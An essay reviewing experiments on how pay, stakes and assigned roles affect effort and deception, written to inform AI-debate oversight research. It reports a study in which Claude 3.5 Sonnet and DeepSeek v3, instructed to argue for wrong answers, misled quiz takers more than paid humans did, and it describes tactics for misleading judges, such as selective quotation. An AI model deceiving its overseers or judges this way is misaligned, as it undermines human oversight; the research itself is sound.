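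In an accounting study by Robert Libby and Marlys Lipe, which Camerer and Hogarth review, performance pay improved recall more than recognition. Participants saw 28 procedures that auditors might look for in a company, and their memory was tested later. Some received a flat $2. Others earned ten cents for each item they got right, and the five best received an extra $5. The group paid for performance worked about three minutes longer. Performance pay raised the average from 9.8 to 12.0 items when participants had to recall the procedures unaided, but only from 15.8 to 16.3 when they had to pick them out from a longer list. People either recognize an item or they don't, so extra effort does little for recognition, but it does help them search their memories.

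Labour and capital can also replace each other. Camerer and Hogarth describe a study of how long students could keep a hand in cold water. Pay and instructions on how to cope with pain each made them last longer, by a similar amount. Camerer and Hogarth also estimate that one session of experience often has roughly the same effect as tripling the pay. Instructions that explain how to perform a task may therefore add more than instructions that only give the aim. A role instruction usually gives only the aim. It could also explain the method, for example by telling a dishonest debater to look for passages that support two readings and to quote them without the sentence that settles the matter.

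In the 74 studies, introducing pay made a difference more often than raising it from a modest level did. Even when pay left the average unchanged, it often made results less variable, mostly because fewer participants gave careless answers. This could matter in an oversight experiment where, for example, three dishonest debaters in ten barely try and the other seven argue as well as they can. A modest bonus might change the effort of only those three, but theirs were the easiest debates to judge. Researchers who report only judge accuracy would not know whether it came from a few poorly argued false cases or from good judgment throughout.

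### How large the average effect is

These results all come from individual experiments or informal reviews of them, and published experiments may exaggerate the effect of pay. A small study gives a noisy estimate, which has to be large to count as statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, or researchers adjust their analyses until they get them, the noisiest published estimates will tend to be too high. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this using 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies. Its basic method uses the relationship between the estimates and their margins of error to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

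Cala and colleagues expressed the effects as partial correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely performance follows pay when other recorded factors are held constant. After correction for publication bias, the effect was about zero in field experiments and 0.07 in the laboratory, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.14. If half of the participants receive performance pay, a correlation of 0.07 corresponds to a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. Garbers and Konradt (2014), in *The effect of financial incentives on performance*, had found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations for payments to individuals, and 0.29 in laboratory studies. Cala and colleagues note that none of the earlier reviews in psychology corrected for publication bias, which may account for part of the difference.

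The corrected figure is a reason not to assume that a bonus will transform an oversight experiment. It does not contradict the decoding results, because Drobner and colleagues studied effort at a routine job, while the 44 studies measured such things as school grades, blood donations and scores in games. Extra effort increases the number of items decoded more easily than it improves a student's grade. Cala and colleagues looked for kinds of experiment in which pay works better and found surprisingly small differences. But only 23% of their estimates came from laboratories, and none of the categories they describe closely resembles arguing a case before a judge.

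### Pleasing the researcher and beating other people

Participants who aren't paid for success may still try hard because they think the researcher wants them to. Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth measured the strength of such demand effects in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018). They told some participants that they expected a higher response than usual, and others that they expected a lower one. People given no hint should respond somewhere in between, so the gap between the two groups limits how far ordinary guesses about the researcher's wishes could distort a result. The gap averaged 0.13 standard deviations across 11 standard tasks. It was several times larger when the researchers told participants they would be doing them a favour by responding higher or lower.

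A role instruction is closer to the open request than to the hint, since it leaves no doubt about what the researcher wants. A demand effect is a contamination in most experiments, but in an unpaid debate it is part of why the dishonest debater argues at all. People respond more to open requests than to hints, which suggests that the wish to please can be a substantial motive. But people who want to please a researcher have most reason to do what the researcher will notice. A transcript shows how many speeches a debater made and how confident they sounded, but not the passages they never looked for, so a debater who wants to please could argue with apparent commitment after little searching.

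In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had online workers alternate between pressing two keys for ten minutes. Workers with no performance pay made about 1,500 presses on average. Three prompts that cost nothing raised this by 15 to 21%. The most effective told workers that many earlier participants had passed 2,000 presses. Another promised to show them afterwards how they ranked against others, and the third told them that the work was important to the researchers.

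Every form of performance pay raised output more than these prompts did, even a rate of one cent per 1,000 presses, which raised it by 24%. A rate a hundred times higher raised it by 43%. Most of the benefit therefore came from being paid anything at all, as Camerer and Hogarth's count of studies suggests. Workers who earned money for a charity also pressed more, but raising the charity's payment from one cent to ten did not increase their output further. They seem to have responded to the cause rather than the amount, and a debater who enjoys the role may likewise work hard regardless of the stakes.

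These results support the use of leaderboards, with some reservations. The promise of a ranking motivated people less than a payment of a cent or two, but it still motivated them, even though they were strangers who would never meet. A ranking probably mattered more to Michael and colleagues' debaters, most of whom were teammates. However, key-pressing is so tedious that a prompt has plenty of room to increase effort, whereas keen debaters may already be near their limit. The experiment doesn't show how these differences balance out, but it makes it unlikely that a leaderboard has no effect on an average participant.

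### When pay makes people do worse

In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini paid students a fixed fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Students with no bonus answered 28.4 questions correctly on average, while those who earned a few extra cents for each correct answer averaged 23.1. With a bonus ten times as large, the average rose to 34.7, and tripling that bonus had no further effect. In a second experiment, pupils collecting donations for charity raised the most when they received no commission.

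The token payment in the key-pressing experiment did not have this effect, perhaps because nobody enjoys pressing keys for its own sake, so the payment had no enjoyment to reduce. A debate is more like an IQ test, since many people find both interesting. Researchers who run debates with enthusiastic volunteers should therefore worry more about a very small bonus than researchers who hire people for dull work.

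Very large rewards can cause a different problem by making people perform worse. For *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), Dan Ariely, Uri Gneezy, George Loewenstein and Nina Mazar had villagers in India play games of memory, creativity and motor skill. Those who could earn as much as they normally spent in several months did worse on most of the games than those who could earn much less. In a related experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a very large bonus made students better at pressing keys but worse at adding numbers. The usual explanation is that people under pressure pay attention to themselves rather than to the task. The students in Nairobi did not get worse with a month's income at stake, so large rewards don't always do harm. But a debater who has to think of a reply while a judge waits may be more exposed to pressure than someone working alone on a written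 puzzle.

Pay can also lead people away from a simple method that works. Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen asked participants to predict from students' grades whether each student had won honours. They supplied a formula that was right 70% of the time and warned that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly followed it and got 66% of the predictions right. Those who earned ten cents per trial trusted their own judgment more often and got 63% right. In two other studies in Camerer and Hogarth's review, paid participants took longer to solve puzzles that require dropping an obvious approach, possibly because they worked harder at that approach.

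A dishonest debater could make either mistake. They might bury one good misleading quotation under weaker ones, or spend the extra time on a reading the judge has already rejected. In a transcript, both mistakes would look like a lack of effort or talent, even though the bonus caused them.

### Where a persuasive false argument belongs

Pay tends to matter most when the work is dull, when people can do it but would rather not, and when extra effort reliably improves the result. Its effect also depends on how difficult the task is. In *How different types of participant payments alter task performance*, 704 people worked on a statistical reasoning problem, presented in five versions, for course credit, a flat fee or performance pay. Performance pay led to the most correct solutions and had the largest effect on moderately difficult versions.

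The evidence is less clear on whether pay improves the quality of work as much as the quantity. Camerer and Hogarth cite a review of 47 studies in which payments mostly increased output, but the six studies that measured quality found only weak effects. Garbers and Konradt reviewed three times as many studies and found a larger effect on quality (0.39 standard deviations) than on quantity (0.28), and a relatively small effect on simple tasks (0.19). The newer review gives more reason to expect that pay could improve an argument, but its figures are not corrected for publication bias.

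Arguing for a false answer involves several kinds of work, and nobody in these studies had to do all of them together. The table matches each kind of work with the closest task that researchers have tested.

| Part of the dishonest debater's job | Nearest tested task | What pay did there |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a long story for usable passages | Recalling items unaided | People worked longer and recalled more |
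| Keeping up the effort over several speeches | Decoding, pressing keys | Output rose clearly |
| Seeing that a passage supports a second reading | Puzzles that need a new approach | Solutions came no faster, and sometimes more slowly |
| Working out what the judge will infer from partial evidence | Wason task, medical-test problems | People took longer but hardly improved |

Real stakes should therefore matter most when a false case depends on thorough searching, because a modest bonus could plausibly keep a debater reading after the first usable quotation. They should matter less when the debater already has the whole text in mind, or when the question is short and the task is mainly to think of a clever interpretation. A debater who enjoys the contest may search thoroughly without a bonus, so pay probably adds the most to instructions for people who take part mainly for the wage.

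Some people are reluctant to mislead a judge, and none of the tested tasks involves that reluctance. If it keeps a debater from searching at all, a bonus could have a larger effect than it has on decoding or recall, because it would compensate for the reluctance as well as the work. But a longer search will not produce a better false case if the debater refuses to use the misleading passages they find.

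Researchers can observe part of a participant's effort directly. In the paper that the earlier model of effort comes from, Smith and Walker treated effort as something an experimenter can only infer from its results. Camerer and Hogarth disagree, and point to experiments that tracked participants' response times, the information they looked up and their pupil size. In a debate about a story, software could log how long the dishonest debater reads and which pages they return to. If a bonus makes the debater search longer but judges are no easier to fool, lack of effort was not why the false cases were weak.

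## Whether higher stakes make people deceive better

Decoding symbols and recalling audit procedures don't require deceiving anyone, but economists and psychologists have studied tasks that do. Economists count how many participants choose to lie when lying pays. Psychologists usually ask participants to lie and count how often listeners notice. A dishonest debater has to be both willing to lie and convincing, and higher stakes could affect the two differently.

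### How often people choose to lie

Uri Gneezy's *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005) pairs a sender with a receiver. Options A and B each divide money between the two players, and only the sender knows the amounts. The sender picks one of two ready-made messages, one saying that A will earn the receiver more and the other saying that B will. The receiver then chooses an option, which determines what both players earn. The option that is better for the sender is always worse for the receiver, so the sender gains from a lie if the receiver believes it. About 78% of receivers followed the message.

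Gneezy varied how much the sender stood to gain and the receiver to lose. People may avoid lying because they dislike it or because they don't want to take the other person's money. To separate these motives, he had another group choose directly between the same divisions of money, without sending a message.

| Sender's gain | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | People who took the extra money when no lie was needed |
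|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

With the receiver's loss fixed at $10, raising the sender's gain from $1 to $10 tripled the rate of lying, but it also more than doubled the share of people who would take the money openly. Dividing the third column by the fourth suggests that, of those willing to take the money, 55%, 40% and 58% would also lie for it. Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik reanalysed the experiment in 2009 and could not rule out that some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. If so, a bigger reward makes more people want the outcome but does little to persuade those who object to lying.

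The receiver's loss matters for debate because a judge who earns money for correct answers is in the receiver's position. When the loss rose from $1 to $10 and the sender's gain stayed at $1, lying fell by half. Paying judges more for correct answers may therefore make dishonest debaters more reluctant to deceive them, unless the debaters' bonuses rise too.

Other experiments have no such victim. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the first number. A report of one to five paid that many Swiss francs, and a six paid nothing. Nobody could check an individual report, but if everyone had been honest, each number would have made up about 16.7% of the reports. Among 389 first-time participants, 35.0% reported a five and only 6.4% reported a six.

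An estimated 39% of people were honest. This is six times the 6.4% who reported a six, because honest people roll a six a sixth of the time and nobody gains by inventing one. By a similar calculation, at most 22% lied to the full extent whenever it paid. Others seem to have lied only partly, since 27.2% claimed four francs, well above the sixth expected if everyone were honest.

People who lie only partially may do so out of conscience or to avoid suspicion. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked other participants to guess how the reports were distributed, and those new to the task expected far more fives than fours, so a four would attract less suspicion. Similarly, a debater who concedes a minor point may be holding back or trying to look trustworthy, and readers can't tell which from a transcript.

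Tripling the payments made little difference. In the sessions that compared the two stake levels, 32.5% of the high-stakes group claimed the top payment, against 39.2% of the ordinary-stakes group. The high-stakes group also reported more sixes. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but with only about 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

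Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, and put the reports on a common scale. On this scale, zero is the average payoff of an honest group, and one means everyone claims the maximum. The average was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The most a participant could gain ranged from a few cents to $50. Within studies that varied the stakes, an extra dollar changed the average by only 0.003.

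Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies*, reviewed 565 experiments, including sender-receiver games and tests that participants marked themselves, both of which the earlier review left out. They list reward size among the factors that affect dishonesty but note that individual studies disagree. Larger rewards increased lying in Gneezy's game but had no clear effect in several die-roll, coin-flip and self-marking experiments. One difference is that the lies in Gneezy's game cost another participant money, so a larger reward can outweigh concern for that person as well as dislike of lying.

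Comparisons between such studies can easily mislead. In *Meaningless Means #3*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) traced 48 of the review's 163 coin-flip results to one paper, in which people in 16 countries could lie to win a Lindt chocolate. People who didn't want the chocolate would have looked honest. Counting that paper as one result instead of 48 raised the average estimate of lying in coin-flip tasks from 30% to 35%. In reply, Gerlach and colleagues corrected some errors and still found much more lying in die-roll tasks than in coin-flip tasks, but they agreed that controlled experiments are the best way to find causes. Studies that randomly assign different rewards for the same lie are therefore better evidence about the effect of stakes.

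*Incentives and Cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) found that larger rewards did not increase lying about a die roll, but did increase it when participants only had to think of a number and say whether it matched one they were then shown. Nobody could have seen the true answer in the number task, so participants had less reason to fear exposure. Janas and colleagues used the same kind of number task and found that people lied more for real bonuses than for hypothetical ones. Money seems to affect lying more when people aren't worried about being found out.

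### Lying with permission

A debater who defends an assigned false answer is telling a *sanctioned lie*, meaning a lie that the experimenter has asked for or permitted. A participant who lies in a die-roll experiment is instead breaking a rule for money.

A small experiment by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi indicates how much this could matter. They let 34 students choose any payment from zero to five francs, without rolling a die. The students could take the maximum without lying, and 85% did. In the main experiment, 35% claimed the maximum, and many of them had really rolled a five. Removing the need to lie had a far larger effect than tripling the reward. An assigned role doesn't go as far, because a debater still says false or misleading things, but it does remove the rule against doing so.

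In further experiments, Abeler and colleagues tested a range of explanations for honesty. Only two fit the results, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. An assigned role largely removes the second reason to be honest, because the researcher already knows that the answer is false and a convincing case for it reflects well on the debater. The role may also weaken the first, since many people don't consider a bluff in poker dishonest, even though they wouldn't lie to the same opponents after the game. The role is more likely to have this effect if the judge has agreed to take part and knows that one side will be wrong.

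Permission to mislead could persuade the reluctant liar in the earlier invented example to prepare. Each hour of preparation gave her $4 of satisfaction but had a lying cost of $7, so she made no effort even for a $20 bonus. Suppose the researcher instead explains that the judge has agreed to hear misleading arguments and will learn the true answer afterwards, and this cuts her lying cost to $1 an hour. She now maximises 4e − e − e², so she prepares for an hour and a half without a bonus, and her chance of fooling the judge rises from 20% to 35%.

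A role instruction could therefore produce more deception than a bonus offered to people who are free to tell the truth. A large minority of people offered only a bonus stay honest at every level of pay that researchers have tried, whereas nearly everyone who accepts an instructed role will at least argue for the false answer. Pay could still make them argue harder. If Kajackaite and Gneezy are right that money has more effect when people don't fear exposure, a bonus should work better for lies the experimenter has approved than for lies the experimenter hasn't.

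People who are allowed to deceive may still have scruples, but experience could reduce them. When 111 of the students in Zurich took part again, the share who claimed four or five francs rose from 52% to 77%. However, Abeler and colleagues found that reports were lower on average in experiments where people reported repeatedly, so practice may not make debaters more comfortable with deception.

### Whether listeners catch motivated liars

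None of this shows that people with more at stake tell better lies. Gneezy's senders chose between two ready-made messages, and the students in Zurich entered a number on a screen, so being better at lying would not have helped in either experiment.

The psychologist Bella DePaulo and her colleagues proposed that a strong wish to succeed can make people worse at lying face to face, an effect they called *motivational impairment*. Speakers who badly want to be believed try to control their face and voice, and the effort can make them seem tense or rehearsed. DePaulo, Keith Lanier and Tracy Davis tested the idea in *Detecting the Deceit of the Motivated Liar* (1983). Judges who could see or hear the speakers found it easier to detect the lies of the more motivated ones. For judges who only read what the speakers had said, those lies were no easier to detect and, if anything, harder.

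Later reviews support part of this account. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined results on 158 possible signs of lying, from speech errors to fidgeting. Most had little or no connection with lying. The signs that were connected tended to be clearer when speakers were motivated to succeed, especially when success mattered to how they saw themselves. Money had less effect. A leaderboard of skill at deception may therefore make liars' nervousness easier to notice than a cash bonus would, at least in person.

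Charles Bond and DePaulo reviewed studies with more than 24,000 judges in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). On average, judges classified 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and accepted 61% of true statements. Speakers who were motivated to be believed looked more deceptive, whether they were lying or telling the truth. Two highly motivated people debating in person might therefore both look suspicious, which would make them harder to believe without helping the judge choose between them.

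In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (2014), Maria Hartwig and Bond estimated that a statistical formula combining several signs of lying would classify nearly 70% of statements correctly, and that this hardly depended on how motivated the speakers were. This doesn't fit easily with the finding that motivation makes individual signs clearer, possibly because such reviews mostly compare motivated speakers in some studies with unmotivated speakers in others, and those studies also differ in the lies, settings and people. Overall, the evidence that motivation impairs liars is suggestive, and any impairment is probably small.

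Most of the lies in this literature were sanctioned by the researchers, who usually need to know which statements are false. Such lies are a reasonable match for those told in an assigned debate but a poor match for a suspect's lies to the police. A 1998 experiment by Thomas Feeley and Mark deTurck compared people who lied at the researcher's request with people who lied to hide their own cheating, but it studied the speakers' behaviour rather than how many listeners each group deceived. *Cues to Deception* offers indirect evidence, since it found that signs of lying were clearer when people lied about their own misdeeds. A debater who defends a false answer about Pashkov has no misdeed to hide, and can probably argue more calmly than someone who does.

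I would therefore not expect unsanctioned liars to be more convincing just because their lies are more serious. Fear of being caught may make them prepare more carefully, but they also have to hide that fear.

### From nervous speakers to written argument

In many oversight experiments, the judge never sees or hears the debaters. Parrish and colleagues, for example, had judges read arguments that writers had produced. Writing removes most of the human signs of lying that Irving and Askell wanted to exclude, and also the main reason to expect high stakes to make a dishonest debater less convincing.

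In *See No Evil* (2010), Jeffrey Hancock, Michael Woodworth and Saurabh Goorha had pairs of strangers talk either face to face or by typed messages, and gave some of the liars a stronger motive to succeed. Motivated liars were particularly hard for their partners to detect when they typed, which the researchers called a motivational enhancement effect. If this effect holds for written debate, experiments with unmotivated liars overstate how well judges would do against motivated ones.

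Time to plan should also help. A speaker has to invent details, remember them and watch the listener all at once, while a writer can do these things one at a time and delete a sentence that sounds evasive. Some signs of lying remain in writing, because liars tend to give fewer details and tell less plausible stories. But few people can steady their voice by trying harder, whereas a motivated writer can work on adding detail and making the story more plausible.

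Another difference from a debate is that people in lie-detection studies mostly talk about their own opinions or experiences, which the listener can't check. A debater makes claims about a text or a set of facts, and an opponent may quote the passage that refutes them. The 54% average is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a debate judge will be, but it does suggest that judges should not expect to identify the dishonest side from its manner.

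### Paid persuaders in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to persuade others of both true and false answers. They recruited 1,242 Americans online, made 354 of them persuaders and gave the other 888 a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024.

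For each question, a random draw determined whether the persuader should argue for the right or the wrong answer. Some questions were general knowledge, and some paired the right answer with an invented one, such as a painting by Edvard Munch called *The Ballet of the Swan*. Others asked for forecasts two weeks ahead, and for these the persuaders saw a recent trend instead of an answer. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful. Each chat lasted at most three minutes.

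Everyone received £5 for a session of about half an hour. The 50 most successful persuaders, about one in seven, each received another £10, and the most accurate quiz takers could win the same amount.

| | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Followed persuader towards the right answer | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Followed persuader towards the wrong answer | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Quiz accuracy with truthful persuasion | 78.0% | 82.4% |
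| Quiz accuracy with deceptive persuasion | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% right. Human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points when they argued for the right answer and lowered it by the same amount when they argued for a wrong one. The 35.4% who chose the wrong answer that a human persuader argued for include many people who would have been wrong anyway. Claude had a larger effect than human persuaders in both directions, and the difference was greater when it argued for wrong answers.

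In a second experiment, 374 people took a quiz with another model, DeepSeek v3. On question types used in both experiments, people followed the model to the wrong answer 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the earlier human persuaders. The model and the human persuaders did not differ significantly when they argued for the right answer.

Neither experiment included human persuaders who received only the £5, so we can't tell whether the prizes made people more persuasive, or by how much. Liu, Salvi and colleagues offered the prizes because they worried that unmotivated people would make the AI look better than it was. The models received only a role instruction, which described the quiz as a consensual game in which lying was allowed, and how well a model deceives on instruction is not evidence of how well people do.

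The contest may also have been a weak incentive, because success depended heavily on how many true answers a persuader happened to receive. At the average success rates, a persuader with seven true answers and three false ones would persuade the quiz taker about 7.0 times, and one with three true and seven false about 5.0 times. Deceiving as well as Claude would have gained a persuader with five false answers about half a success. Persuaders who understood this had little reason to think more effort would win the prize.

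The human persuaders' chats don't suggest that they tried very hard. They wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70, though the time limit favoured Claude because it types instantly. Some people did lie inventively. One claimed that Darwin had sailed on the *Terrier*, "named after the boat builder's favorite dog breed", and then claimed to have read Darwin's letters. Another, who had the same chance of a prize, had to argue that Luther was the reformer's first name. This person began with "I finally know the answer!! Its true" and offered nothing that might convince a doubtful reader.

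The corrected laboratory estimate is that pay improves performance in general by 0.14 standard deviations. If it improved deception by the same amount, quiz takers would follow paid persuaders to the wrong answer about four percentage points more often than unpaid ones. An experiment that added an unpaid group would need roughly 800 persuaders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

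### What stakes can supply

Higher stakes probably help a dishonest debater most before the argument starts, by encouraging them to search longer for material and think more about what the judge will ask. The quiz left almost no time for this. After the judge becomes suspicious, someone with nothing to lose might give up, but higher stakes should help a debater persist and try other tactics, such as conceding a harmless point.

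Higher pay does less to improve skills that take practice, at least within a single session. The human persuaders in the quiz were no more successful on the tenth question than on the first, despite the prizes. Each persuader faced the same quiz taker throughout, so growing distrust could have hidden some improvement. Still, the result fits Camerer and Hogarth's view that people rarely acquire useful skills in an hour or two.

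Some people also start with an advantage in deceiving others. In a 2008 review of individual differences, Bond and DePaulo found that people vary little in their ability to detect lies but a great deal in how honest they seem, whether or not they are lying. Part of that advantage comes from face and voice and would disappear in writing, where a talent for finding a second meaning in a passage probably matters more. Higher stakes can't give participants such talents, though they can attract people who already have them to an experiment.

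Researchers could use a first round to select the best liars, but a single session is a poor guide. Each persuader had only about five deceptive questions, so even if all were equally skilled, their success rates would typically differ from the average by about 21 percentage points by chance. In the quiz, they differed by 28 points, and some of the excess must have come from easier questions and more trusting partners. To find people who are reliably good at deception, researchers would have to test each of them over many questions and with several judges.

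## Paid advocates arguing before uninformed judges

The people who tried to mislead quiz takers for a prize had no opponent to correct them. In a court, two advocates with something to gain argue opposite sides before a judge or jury that knows less than they do. Economists have modelled this arrangement, and since the 1970s researchers have recreated parts of it in the lab with real payments. None of the experiments below compared the same assigned role with and without pay, but they show how people behave when they have a side to argue and money depends on the outcome.

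### Why an employer might prefer partisans

Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, modelled people who try to influence a decision by supplying verifiable information. These people can hide facts but can't invent them. A sophisticated judge may need only one such party, because the judge can draw conclusions from what that party leaves out. If a seller can prove that a car passed each of ten inspections but mentions only eight, a buyer who knows about all ten will assume that it failed the other two. To do this, the buyer has to know what the seller could have shown and what the seller wants. For less informed judges, competition between the parties is not generally enough, but it works when their interests are sufficiently opposed, because one party will then want to reveal what another wants to hide.

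The judge in the Pashkov consultancy lacked this knowledge, and an opponent would have had a reason to supply the missing lines. The model fits quotations from a story fairly well, because a debater can't make them up, but it fits interpretations less well, because a debater can still give a false account of why Pashkov acted.

Milgrom and Roberts studied whether parties reveal what they know. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked who will gather the information in the first place. In their model, a decision maker can change a policy in one of two opposite directions or leave it unchanged. Evidence may exist for each direction, and evidence for both cancels out. Pay can depend only on the final decision. An investigator who searches both sides and finds evidence for both leaves the policy unchanged, which is also the result if the investigator never searches. Paying for a change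 therefore discourages investigators from searching both sides, and paying for no change rewards them for not searching at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that searching one side costs $3 in effort and succeeds a quarter of the time. An advocate wins when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens with probability ¼ × ¾, or 3/16. A $16 prize makes her search just worthwhile, and paying two advocates costs $6 on average. A neutral investigator who earns a prize for a change in either direction has a 4/16 chance of earning it after searching one side and a 6/16 chance after searching both. The second search costs another $3 but adds only 2/16, so the prize has to be $24, and paying the investigator costs $9 on average. If each search succeeded half the time or more, a second search wouldn't raise the chance of earning the prize, so no prize would be large enough to make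 it worthwhile.

An employer might avoid the problem by paying directly for evidence. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to such contracts and finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially when they argue against each other. A bonus for each judge persuaded is the kind of contract Dewatripont and Tirole had in mind. In their model, an advocate who is assigned a side but offered no prize for winning would not search for evidence, although real people have other motives.

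### Searching for a weak case

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested how hard advocates search for facts. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a case about a bar fight. Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him down and threw something at him, and the judge had to decide whether this was self-defence. Students bought facts about the case with points, in five rounds, and each additional fact cost more than the last. They believed their earnings would depend partly on the points they had left.

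Half of the students were partisans. They were told to advance one man's interests, and their pay depended partly on a favourable verdict. The others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The experimenters also controlled how many favourable facts each student found.

| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Average facts bought by partisans | Average facts bought by neutral students |
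|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. Partisans searched harder than neutral students when most of the evidence was against their side, and otherwise seem to have stopped once they had a good enough case. This is encouraging for oversight research, because the evidence is usually against a dishonest debater too. A dishonest debater with both a role and a stake may search the story more thoroughly than an honest opponent who already has the decisive passage.

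The partisans also hid nearly everything that hurt their side. Their selectivity was scored on an index where 0 means passing on the same mix of facts as the student found and 1 means passing on only favourable ones. Partisan groups averaged between 0.81 and 0.97, and neutral groups below 0.15. When two partisans faced each other over balanced evidence, their omissions cancelled out. When the evidence favoured one side by 75 to 25, the judge received a mix of about 64 to 36, because the partisan with the weaker case had collected more facts. Two neutral students passed on roughly the mix they had found.

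Opposing advocates made a one-sided case look closer than it was. A judge who counted facts would still have leaned the right way, but with less confidence. When a partisan faced a neutral student, balanced evidence reached the judge as 60 to 40 in the partisan's favour. The same distortion could occur in an oversight experiment where only one debater cares about winning, which is a reason to motivate both sides.

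The results support Dewatripont and Tirole only in part. Advocates with weak cases did search more, but pairs of partisans did not give the judge significantly more distinct facts than other pairs. Because every partisan received both a role and a financial stake, the experiment can't show whether the role alone would have produced the extra searching. It also didn't require any partisan to say something false.

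### When the opponent knows where to look

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, compared two ways of uncovering a fact that one party wanted to hide. In the adversarial procedure, the parties asked the questions, and in the inquisitorial one, the judge did. The inquisitorial procedure was more effective when only one party knew anything about the hidden fact, while the adversarial procedure was more effective when the opposing party had a clue about it.

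Most debate experiments give both debaters the same material, which favours an adversarial procedure. If one AI debater had evidence that the other could not see, an opponent might add much less. A follow-up study, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000), looked at cases where the decisive facts stayed hidden. Judges in the adversarial procedure tended more strongly to divide the disputed money equally. A debate judge has to choose one answer instead, so the same uncertainty would push judge accuracy towards 50%.

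Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four earlier experimental studies comparing how well the two procedures find facts, two of them by Block and his colleagues.

### Speakers who earn money from other people's mistakes

Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins studied a single paid speaker in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), a book about how poorly informed citizens decide whom to trust. According to their theory, a listener should ignore a speaker whose interests probably conflict with the listener's, unless something such as a penalty or a good chance of being checked discourages lying. They tested this with coin tosses that the listener could not see.

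In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) added a second speaker whose interests opposed the first's. They gave 324 students maths problems from a university entrance test, each with two possible answers. Students had a minute per problem, gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, the experimenter picked two participants as experts and showed them the answer, and each then reported "a" or "b" to the rest. One expert gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who didn't. The other expert's payments were the reverse. Listeners knew that the experts had opposite interests, but not which expert gained when they answered correctly.

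The experts had a financial reason to mislead and were free to lie, but nobody instructed them to. Their position was the opposite of being instructed to play a role without pay. Some versions added fines for lying or a chance that the experimenter would replace false reports with true ones. In another version, the experts exchanged up to three rounds of reasons, and listeners read the transcript.

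| Condition | Change in truthful reports, compared with competition alone | Change in listeners' chance of a correct answer, compared with no experts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | +14 points (not significant) |
| $1 fine for lying | +41 points | +51 points |
| $5 fine for lying | +45 points | +50 points |
| $15 fine for lying | +44 points | +56 points |
| 50% chance of checking, no fine | No significant change | +23 points |
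| 50% chance of checking, $1 fine if caught | +41 points | +46 points |
| Exchange of reasons | No significant change | +44 points |

With competition alone, listeners benefited mainly when both experts told the truth, which raised their chance of a correct answer by 37 percentage points. Listeners seem to have assumed that two identical reports were true, and they were nearly always right, because both experts lied on only two occasions. Some experts therefore told the truth even though they earned money only from wrong answers. This fits the evidence on *lying costs* and suggests that people paid to mislead may not try to.

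The fines increased honesty more than their size would suggest. A dishonest expert was $1 better off for each listener persuaded to switch from the right answer to the wrong one, gaining 50 cents instead of losing 50. With the usual 11 listeners, an expert could gain at most $11 by lying, so a $15 fine made lying unprofitable. With a $1 fine, lying was still profitable if it would fool at least two people. The three fines nevertheless increased honesty by similar amounts, though the estimates are imprecise.

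One explanation, which Boudreau and McCubbins discuss, is that experts may have thought a problem was too easy for many listeners to fall for a lie. Another is that even a small fine marks lying as wrong. If so, a debate rule that punishes false statements could make human debaters much more timid than it would make an AI whose training treats the penalty as a small deduction from its reward. Researchers who test the rule on people might then overestimate how well it would work on an AI.

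The exchange of reasons comes closest to a debate. In these sessions, the expert with opposed interests always lied and the other always told the truth, so listeners could not learn anything from the experts agreeing. They still did significantly better than listeners who heard only the experts' answers. Under standard theory, such talk helps only when a reason is clear enough for the listener to check, as many reasons about maths problems probably were. This is direct evidence that arguments can help a judge even when one expert has a real incentive to deceive, at least if the judge can check some of the steps.

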